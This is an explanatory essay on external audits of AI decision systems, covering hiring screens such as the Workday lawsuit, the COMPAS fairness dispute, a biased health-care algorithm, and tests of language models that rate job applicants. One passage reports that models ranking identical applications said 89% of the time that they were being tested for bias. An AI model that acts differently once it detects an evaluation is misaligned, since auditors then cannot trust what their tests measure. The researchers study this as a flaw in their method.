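# External audits of what AI systems do to the people they affect

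## What an external audit of outcomes is

An external audit of an automated system is an examination by a body outside the organisation that builds or uses it. Employers use automated systems to screen job applicants, public agencies use them to pick out people for investigation, and hospitals use them to advise clinicians. An audit of outcomes examines how such use affects people, for example through a rejection, a lower wage or a missed diagnosis. Researchers, journalists, public auditors, worker organisations and commercial firms all do this work, but their access and independence vary widely.

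Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, is an example of the situations these audits address. Mobley is a Black man over forty with a finance degree. He says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. These details come from his complaint, as summarised in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At that stage, a court takes a plaintiff's allegations as true without testing them. The timing of the rejection suggests that no person read the application, but Mobley cannot see whether a program turned him down, on what grounds, or who chose its settings.

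The companies involved may not know much more. Screening systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain, according to Charlotte Burrows's *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In filings of November 2026, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says that each customer turns on and configures the screening features. The court has allowed Mobley's federal claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. A hearing on whether the case can go ahead as a class action is set for March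 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

In audit terms, the employer in such a case is the operator, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. Workday is the vendor, which builds and sells the system. The applicants are the affected people, a term that also covers those who never use the software that scores them.

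### Who does the auditing

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) defines an audit broadly as an independent examination that ends in an opinion, and more narrowly as a comparison of an organisation's past or present behaviour with a standard fixed beforehand. Automated systems often have no such standard. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, warns that an audit without commonly agreed standards can give advice but no assurance. Outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, the regulators found few specific rules and nothing to stop auditors of unproven quality from entering the market.

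An operator or vendor can audit itself. Its staff can usually reach the code, training data and logs, and they can fix what they find before release. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. Internal auditors also tend to focus on the company's legal and commercial risks. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a company that makes policing software focuses on the police who buy it, though the people being policed may want something quite different.

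The operator can also hire a firm to do the audit. The operator then invites and pays the auditor, and may control what is published. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, a vendor of hiring assessments, where conflicting accounts followed because HireVue mediated publication. A hired firm is outside the organisation, so its work is an external audit in the sense used above, but Raji and colleagues reserve "external oversight" for people with no employment or contractual tie to the company being audited. Both usages are common, so a reader of any audit has to find out who chose the auditor and who paid. A legal duty to commission an audit, such as New York City's for hiring tools, does not by itself establish either fact.

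Auditors with no tie to the operator include journalists, academics, campaign groups and regulators. They start audits on their own initiative, and most get little access. The UK regulators heard that organisations were reluctant to co-operate and that auditors who scrape data (copy it automatically from web pages) risk legal sanctions. Regulators are the exception. Britain's competition authority, for example, can require a business to hand over data and code.

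Raji and colleagues note that, by professional convention, the work of academics, journalists and non-profits does not count as auditing. That convention would exclude some of the most consequential examinations of AI systems. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender were much more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. The US standards institute had been testing face recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it had missed that some products misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

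### What the auditor examines

Some audits consist mainly of reading documents such as risk assessments, governance policies and technical descriptions. Under the EU's AI Act, independent organisations designated by member states do this for certain high-risk systems, along with some testing. Reading these documents can show that a company has a procedure for catching unfair rejections, but not that the procedure has caught any.

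Other auditors inspect how the system works. Australia's competition regulator examined the algorithms of the hotel comparison site Trivago and found that the ranking gave more weight to hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions than to those with the cheapest rates. Customers would have had trouble proving this by comparing prices. Such inspections need access that most uninvited auditors lack, and they examine only the software, not its effects on people.

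An audit of outcomes examines what happens to people after a system produces an output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The outcome depends on what people do with that output. UK regulators use the term "decision architecture" for the whole arrangement, including any human review. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites research in which judges followed the recommendations of risk-scoring tools inconsistently, which may have brought back biases that the tools were supposed to remove. An audit of the tools alone would have missed this.

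Even a test of outputs can depend on how people use the system. The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the group had used a confidence threshold of 80% when the company recommended 99% for public safety work. The group replied that 80% was the product's default setting. Vecchione and colleagues favor testing under actual conditions of use. That seems clearly right for an audit of outcomes, because the people the police stop are affected by whatever threshold the police left in place.

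### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool recommends or advances, here 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

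The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a difference in selection rates that is large enough, and unlikely enough to be chance, to call for legal scrutiny. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. If 39 women had advanced instead of 40, it would be 0.78, below the threshold.

The ratio does not depend on how many people applied. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.8, but a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 15% of the time even if men and women had the same underlying chance of advancing. If 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women advance, the ratio is still 0.8, but such a gap would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. An auditor therefore needs a significance test as well as the ratio. The ratio is also the same whether the tool advances 50% of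 men and 40% of women or 5% and 4%, although the gap is ten percentage points in the first case and one in the second.

US law recognises two theories of discrimination, according to the employment law firm Ogletree. Disparate treatment is intentional: the employer treats someone less favourably because of a trait the law protects, such as race, sex or disability. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not the employer intended it. The four-fifths rule was developed for disparate impact, and a low ratio started an inquiry but did not decide its outcome. Under the federal guidelines that contain the rule, an employer whose procedure produced adverse impact had to conduct a formal study to show that the procedure was job-related, as a legal analysis on Mondaq explains.

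The legal standing of those guidelines is now in doubt. NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* recounts that four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations, and the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face disparate impact claims under the Civil Rights Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Auditors can still calculate the ratio whatever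 happens to the guidelines, but US employers may feel less pressure to respond to a low one.

### The origin in paired tests

Outsiders were testing decision-makers for discrimination long before the decisions involved software. Vecchione and colleagues trace the practice to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document race relations in their own towns. In these "community self-surveys", researchers trained residents to collect the data. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, and some later met with the businesses they had studied to discuss the findings.

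After civil rights laws were passed, tests became a way to enforce them. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies, carried out with community groups, of how landlords and estate agents treated Black tenants and buyers. In a paired test, two people of different races, matched on age, appearance and other relevant features, seek the same housing, and researchers compare how they are treated. A consistent difference points to race, though the two people may still differ in other small ways.

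Written applications removed that problem. In a correspondence study, researchers invent applicants on paper and vary one characteristic at a time. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads, sending each employer four résumés with white- or Black-sounding names. Mökander reports that résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. That is an impact ratio of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, well under four-fifths.

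A correspondence study shows whether changing only the name on a résumé changes the response, while an impact ratio from real applicants shows whether groups fare differently for any reason. A tool could therefore pass the first test and fail the second, for example because the groups' résumés differ.

Correspondence studies also cover only one stage of a longer process. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues analysed more than 100 audit studies of hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer, and found substantial further discrimination after the callback. Tests of software use the same method and have the same limits. Researchers now write programs that pose as users. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* had 100 such programs watch TikTok videos and recorded what the platform recommended.

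### Consent, expertise and representation

A correspondence study works only if the employer does not know about it. Researchers therefore deliberately conduct many external audits without the operator's consent. They defend the deception partly by limiting the harm it does. An extra résumé takes a recruiter little time, whereas a tester who turns up for an interview may displace a genuine candidate. Vecchione and colleagues give this as one reason why so many studies stop at the callback. Researchers thus know more about callbacks than about later stages of hiring, partly because of the ethics of deceiving employers.

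When researchers audit a vendor's stored decisions, such as those of the hiring-assessment company pymetrics, the vendor's permission does not amount to consent from the applicants whose data they use. By contrast, the news organisation The Markup got consent directly from a panel of people, who agreed to install a special browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them.

The operator and participants may all co-operate willingly with an audit even though nobody was free to decline the system being audited. To apply for jobs he found through advertisements, Mobley had to create an account on Workday's platform and submit his work history, and for many of the jobs he also had to take an assessment or personality test. He could refuse only by not applying.

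An audit's results also depend on whose expertise the auditor draws on. Technical expertise is knowledge of how the system and its data work, and someone who has it can calculate an impact ratio and judge whether chance explains it. Professional expertise belongs to people trained in the work that the system advises, scores or partly replaces. An experienced recruiter, for example, can judge whether a personality test is relevant to a help-desk job. Lived expertise comes from being affected by the system. Mobley, who has anxiety and depression, alleges that such tests are likely to reveal these conditions and screen out people who have them. A statistician with no disability data could miss that. Legislators sometimes decide in advance whose expertise can be used. Raji and colleagues noted in 2022 that the EU's Digital Services Act allowed academic researchers, but no other outsiders, access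 to platforms.

Affected people who take part in an audit do not automatically represent everyone else who is affected. An auditor can use a statistical sample to estimate how common a problem is, because the sample resembles the population, but nobody in it has authority to accept a compromise for the rest. Affected people can give that authority to a delegate they choose, and can replace a delegate who uses it badly, but one delegate's experience may be unusual. An organisation with a mandate, such as a trade union, speaks for its members under rules set by them or by law, and has a weaker claim to speak for people who never joined. Expertise does not confer a mandate either. The non-profit Business for Social Responsibility assessed the human rights effects of Facebook's presence in Myanmar, but it was commissioned by Facebook rather than by the people affected.

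According to Bot Mutiny, more than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim in Mobley's case against Workday, and the proposed classes could cover millions. These people chose to join, so their number can't be used to estimate what share of all applicants the software rejected, let alone what share it rejected unfairly.

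## Why a measurement alone cannot say whether an outcome is acceptable

An impact ratio compares how often a system selects people from different groups, but it doesn't show whether the system was right about them. Sometimes an auditor can check this later by seeing whether the event the system predicted happened, and can then count the system's mistakes in each group. There are several ways to count mistakes, and a system that looks equal on one count will usually look unequal on another. An argument over a criminal justice tool called COMPAS made this widely known in 2016.

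### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, sold by Northpointe (now Equivant), estimates a defendant's risk of recidivism, or committing another offence. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire on arrival in jail, and the software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10. The county used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, compared two people arrested in Broward County, Florida. An 18-year-old Black woman had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and a 41-year-old white man had shoplifted tools of similar value. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 and him a 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving eight years for stealing from a warehouse. Two cases picked by journalists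 prove little about thousands of others, so the claim of bias rests on the statistical analysis behind the story.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the reporters' method. They used Florida's open-records laws to obtain from the sheriff's office the scores of all 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

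Among defendants whom police did not arrest again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk (the false positive rate, or FPR). Among those whom police did arrest again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk (the false negative rate, or FNR). Both kinds of error favoured white defendants.

Northpointe replied with a different measure, the share of people rated higher risk by COMPAS who went on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own figures, this share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. It is called the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, and a tool with equal precision in each group has "predictive parity". In a related defence, Anthony Flores and two colleagues found that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending regardless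 of the defendant's race.

Both sides had overlooked an error in the data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people it could not follow for two years, but only if they had not reoffended. The data therefore wrongly included 998 recidivists. Removing them lowers the base rate (the share of a group that reoffends), which also lowers precision. The false positive rate stays the same because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

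| | Black defendants, ProPublica | White defendants, ProPublica | Black defendants, Barenstein | White defendants, Barenstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% | 43% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 55% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction, and the vendor's case is slightly weaker because the gap in precision grows from four percentage points to six. The correction also shows that about half of the people COMPAS rated higher risk were not arrested again, whatever their race.

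ProPublica compared scores with later arrests, so its analysis does not show how many people stayed in jail because of a score. Barenstein says it is unclear how much judges relied on the scores when setting bail, though he cites work by Cowgill that found a non-trivial effect at the boundaries between risk categories.

### The identity behind the dispute

ProPublica and Northpointe were both describing the same table of results, and simple arithmetic connects their figures. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them reoffend. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of these people, so it makes (1 − FNR) × pN correct flags. Since precision is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

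FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, a gap that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as typical of arrest data from more and less heavily policed communities. In group A, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. At a precision of 0.6, it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%. In group B, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who do not, so the false positive rate is about 17%.

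Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. This difference follows from the groups' different base rates of reoffending, and it can arise without any programmer treating the groups differently.

### What the theorems prove

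Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain the COMPAS figures. If a tool has equal precision in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate and its false negative rate cannot both be the same across the groups, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly and so has a false positive rate of zero in both.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. They set three conditions:

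- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70% turn out to be positive cases (here, people who reoffend).
- Balance for the positive class: positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negative cases have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its positive cases, and x the average score of its negative cases. Two of the conditions require x and y to be the same in each group. The third, calibration, makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x. Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If p differs between the groups, x and y can stay the same only if x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction.

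Even when base rates are equal, meeting all three conditions does not guarantee that the scores are useful. Giving everybody the same score can meet them, but it would not help a judge tell people apart. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a panel of experienced probation officers would not remove the conflict between the conditions.

Equal selection rates, which the four-fifths rule tests for, also conflict with the other criteria. COMPAS rated 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants as low risk, an impact ratio of 0.63. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof by Barocas and colleagues that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible in the same general circumstances. An employer's tool may therefore pass the four-fifths rule but fail another reasonable test, and readers could not tell this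 from the published ratio.

The theorems are limited to yes-or-no outcomes and take base rates as given. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an example with a non-binary outcome in which an imperfect prediction meets both calibration and balance even though the groups' averages differ. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that if people change their behaviour in response to a rule, some rules can achieve equal precision and equal error rates together. An auditor would still need evidence that a particular court or employer had found such a rule.

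### Relaxing a condition

One response is to give up one of the equalities, and Chouldechova sets out the options. In the example above, the tool could cut group A's false positive rate from 40% to 17% and keep precision at 0.6 only by missing 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. In the COMPAS data, the same adjustment would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%.

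The operator could instead let precision differ. If both groups had a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40%, a flagged person would have a 67% chance of reoffending in group A and a 46% chance in group B. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice, and an operator can do it by setting a different cut-off for each group. But as Kleinberg and colleagues explain, a judge then has a reason to treat people with the same label differently depending on their group.

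Approximate equality may be enough. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that many models can meet seemingly incompatible criteria if the conditions are loosened slightly. This helps less when the gap in base rates is larger. With the same error rates as before but base rates of 50% and 45%, 67% of the people flagged in one group would reoffend and 62% in the other, a difference many people could accept. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the difference would be 21 percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the groups must come close to equal base rates or the score must come close to perfect prediction as the permitted differences shrink towards zero. Someone still has to decide how large a difference to permit.

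### Weighing errors by their costs

A second response is to compare how much harm each error does, rather than comparing rates. Suppose that releasing someone who reoffends is k times as bad as detaining someone who would not reoffend. For a person whose chance of reoffending is r, detention does less expected harm when kr > 1 − r, or equivalently when r > 1/(1 + k).

Chouldechova cites estimates of k that range from 2.6 to upwards of 15. A court should detain anyone whose risk is above 28% if k is 2.6, but anyone whose risk is above 6% if k is 15. In Barenstein's corrected data, police rearrested 24% of the defendants whom COMPAS had rated low risk, so the average "low risk" defendant would go free if k is 2.6 and stay in jail if it is 15. An auditor can work out the consequences of any value of k but cannot find the right value in the arrest records. A defendant with a job to lose would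 probably choose a different value from a shopkeeper who has just been robbed.

The harm also depends on what a label leads to. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives people rated high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average extra penalty for Black defendants compared with white defendants is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the choice were between a year in jail and no jail, the COMPAS error rates would mean 11 extra weeks on average. Other programmes use risk scores to decide who gets help, so a wrong "low risk" label does the damage, and the same error rates would favour Black people.

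*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that several definitions of fairness based on people's utility, meaning how much they gain or lose, are also incompatible with one another, so counting harms and benefits does not remove the conflict between groups.

### Questioning the base rates

A third response is to ask whether the base rates really differ, as the theorems assume. COMPAS and its critics both used arrests to measure reoffending, and an arrest is an imperfect sign of an offence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people who reoffended will therefore appear in the data as people who did not.

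This matters most if police catch offenders in one group more often than in another. Suppose 60% of people reoffend in both groups of the earlier example, and police arrest five out of six of these reoffenders in group A but only half in group B. Arrest records will show base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Of the 700 people in group B who appear not to have reoffended, 300 did. All the error rates in an audit of those records would be wrong, and an auditor could not tell from the records, because they would look the same if the difference in offending were real.

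*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) concludes that an algorithm's true fairness may differ significantly from its fairness on biased data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises objections by Bao and colleagues to how the COMPAS data records race and reoffending. The paper still uses the data, but only for a technical comparison with earlier results.

Statistical adjustment alone cannot show whether an outcome is acceptable, because someone has to decide which factors are legitimate reasons for a difference between groups. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and still 1.7 times higher after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues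 that auditors need such methods because a raw gap can combine unjustifiable bias with the effect of legitimate factors. But even a criminal record, an obvious candidate for a legitimate factor, depends partly on whom the police chose to stop.

Altering data to equalize base rates can hide a problem. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data to give groups equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%. An auditor should at least publish the base rate beside every error rate. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested four prediction tasks and found that five of the rates it reported changed meaning when paired with a baseline from the same audit.

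### A system that predicted the wrong thing

A system can also do harm because its target is poorly chosen, even if it predicts that target accurately and equally well for every group. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools like it score roughly 200 million people a year.

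Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the target it was built to predict and the patients' later medical records, a level of access that outside auditors rarely get. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis.

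The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who tested the scores against the costs they were meant to predict would have found little wrong, much as Northpointe did with COMPAS.

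Obermeyer and colleagues then compared patients' health. At the 97th percentile score, which triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so they might understate illness in people with poor access to care, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score. This happened because health care spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicted spending correctly underestimated Black patients' need.

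To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a correction, replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers tested a change of target separately and found a smaller effect than this rise, which many accounts mistakenly attribute to such a change. They trained new models on different targets and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The larger rise shows how far selection was from treating equally sick patients equally, while the smaller one is a better guide to what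 a hospital could expect from retraining the model.

Doctors had the final say over many enrolments and corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

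### Whether auditors should examine the objective

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that audits often start too late, and they cite the health algorithm as evidence. They argue that a technical audit can lend authority to an unequal policy if an institution has already decided what to predict. They want auditors to establish who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision.

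Operators might understandably object when an auditor rejects their objective, because the auditor is then making policy without a mandate. Hospital managers are accountable for a care programme's goals, and legislators are accountable for the grounds on which a court may detain people. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, because the programme existed partly to reduce costs.

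Much of the work of examining an objective is factual, though. The algorithm's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs, and anyone with the medical records could check whether cost was a good proxy for need. The researchers could also show a hospital what it would gain and lose by switching targets. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, while the group's share of total costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%. A hospital that cared mainly about costs could still keep the old target after seeing those figures, but it would have to defend that choice.

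An auditor could ask similar questions about COMPAS. Its recidivism score predicts any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, and ProPublica's count included offences as minor as driving with an expired licence. Broward County was deciding whom to release before trial. An auditor could reasonably ask why a judge should base that decision on a two-year forecast that includes minor offences, without taking any view on bail.

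The objection also assumes that auditors are neutral if they don't question the system's objective. ProPublica chose to compare false positive rates and Northpointe chose to compare precision, and each choice largely determined the verdict. An auditor who tests a score only against the operator's target has accepted that target, whether or not the auditor admits it in the report.

The objection is much stronger when an operator's purpose is clear and the auditor disagrees with it. If a court openly decides to detain everyone with more than a 6% chance of reoffending, an auditor can report how many people the court will jail who would have committed no crime. Statistical training does not give the auditor special authority to call that number too high. Defendants, victims and voters all have a claim to be heard. Panels that include affected people are one way to hear them, but the law does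 not always require their involvement. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the EU's AI Act only encourages operators to involve affected groups "where appropriate" when they assess a system's effect on fundamental rights.

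## Tests run from outside with controlled inputs

An auditor can test a system with made-up inputs, without the arrest records that ProPublica needed to count COMPAS's errors or the hospital medical files that Obermeyer and colleagues needed. As in a correspondence study, the auditor changes one feature, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the outputs. If the outputs keep differing in the same direction over many pairs, the feature caused the difference, because nothing else varied.

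Software is in one way easier to test than a recruiter, because a program can score the same résumé under any number of names, while a recruiter who received it under two would become suspicious. But how much an auditor can vary depends on how much of the system they can access.

### Photographs sent to a public service

Many companies let anyone send data to their AI systems over the internet for a small fee. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used this kind of access in spring 2017 to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two existing collections of test photographs, so a product could fail badly on darker-skinned women and still get a good overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic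 countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types.

Each product labelled 88% to 94% of all the faces correctly. But Microsoft's product mislabelled 20.8% of darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%, while none mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

This is a weaker control than swapping a name, because the photographs showed different people and the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African members, whose portraits were of consistent quality. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%, so image quality was not the main cause. Skin colour alone may not be the main cause either, since the researchers note that it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. An engineer fixing the product would need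 to know the cause, but a buyer could act on the error rates alone.

### Language models that rate job applicants

Text is easier to control than faces. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to get real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and studied the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. First they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, rate each applicant from 1 to 5, and calculated impact ratios from the ratings. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. If a 4 also counted, white applicants passed more often. These estimates were imprecise, and the differences could reflect bias in the model, differences in qualifications, or both.

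The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, titles and pronouns. They gave these to eight models, which on average rated the female versions moderately higher than the male ones, and generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions higher than the white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers rewrote the instructions and when they switched to a mostly white district in West Virginia. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the cause is post-training, a later stage of development in which companies try to correct biases, among other things. The differences were often only a few percentage points, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing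 Large Language Models*.

Later tests have found bias in different directions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of short fictional profiles that differed only in the name, and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone call. GPT-3.5 advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to three points.

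Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models. But they tested only one older model, and Gaebler and colleagues had found the opposite bias in a slightly later version of it. The two tests also used different jobs, application lengths and answer formats, any of which could explain the disagreement.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined the form of the question by giving five newer models the same profiles and asking for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage showed a difference between groups that survived correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place in the ranking, which was at least comparable to any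 effect of race or gender. The researchers also planted artificial disparities in some of the data to test whether their method would detect them. It reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so names could still have small effects.

The researchers also found a problem with the method. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models said it was a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. But a test that always ends in a tie cannot measure a racial preference. The researchers therefore had the models rank candidates of differing quality and balanced the names across many requests. The models then volunteered only about 2% of the time that they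 were being tested, and the rankings still showed no racial difference.

A model that shortlists evenly may still treat people unequally in another task. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. But gender was not the only difference between the versions, because the researchers had described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". In a follow-up on 300 résumés with identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. An employer that uses a model to shortlist applicants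 and suggest their pay should test both uses.

An average can also hide an effect. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly in the extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable in both directions. If changing a name gains some people an interview and loses as many others theirs, the selection rates remain equal and an impact ratio will not reveal the effect.

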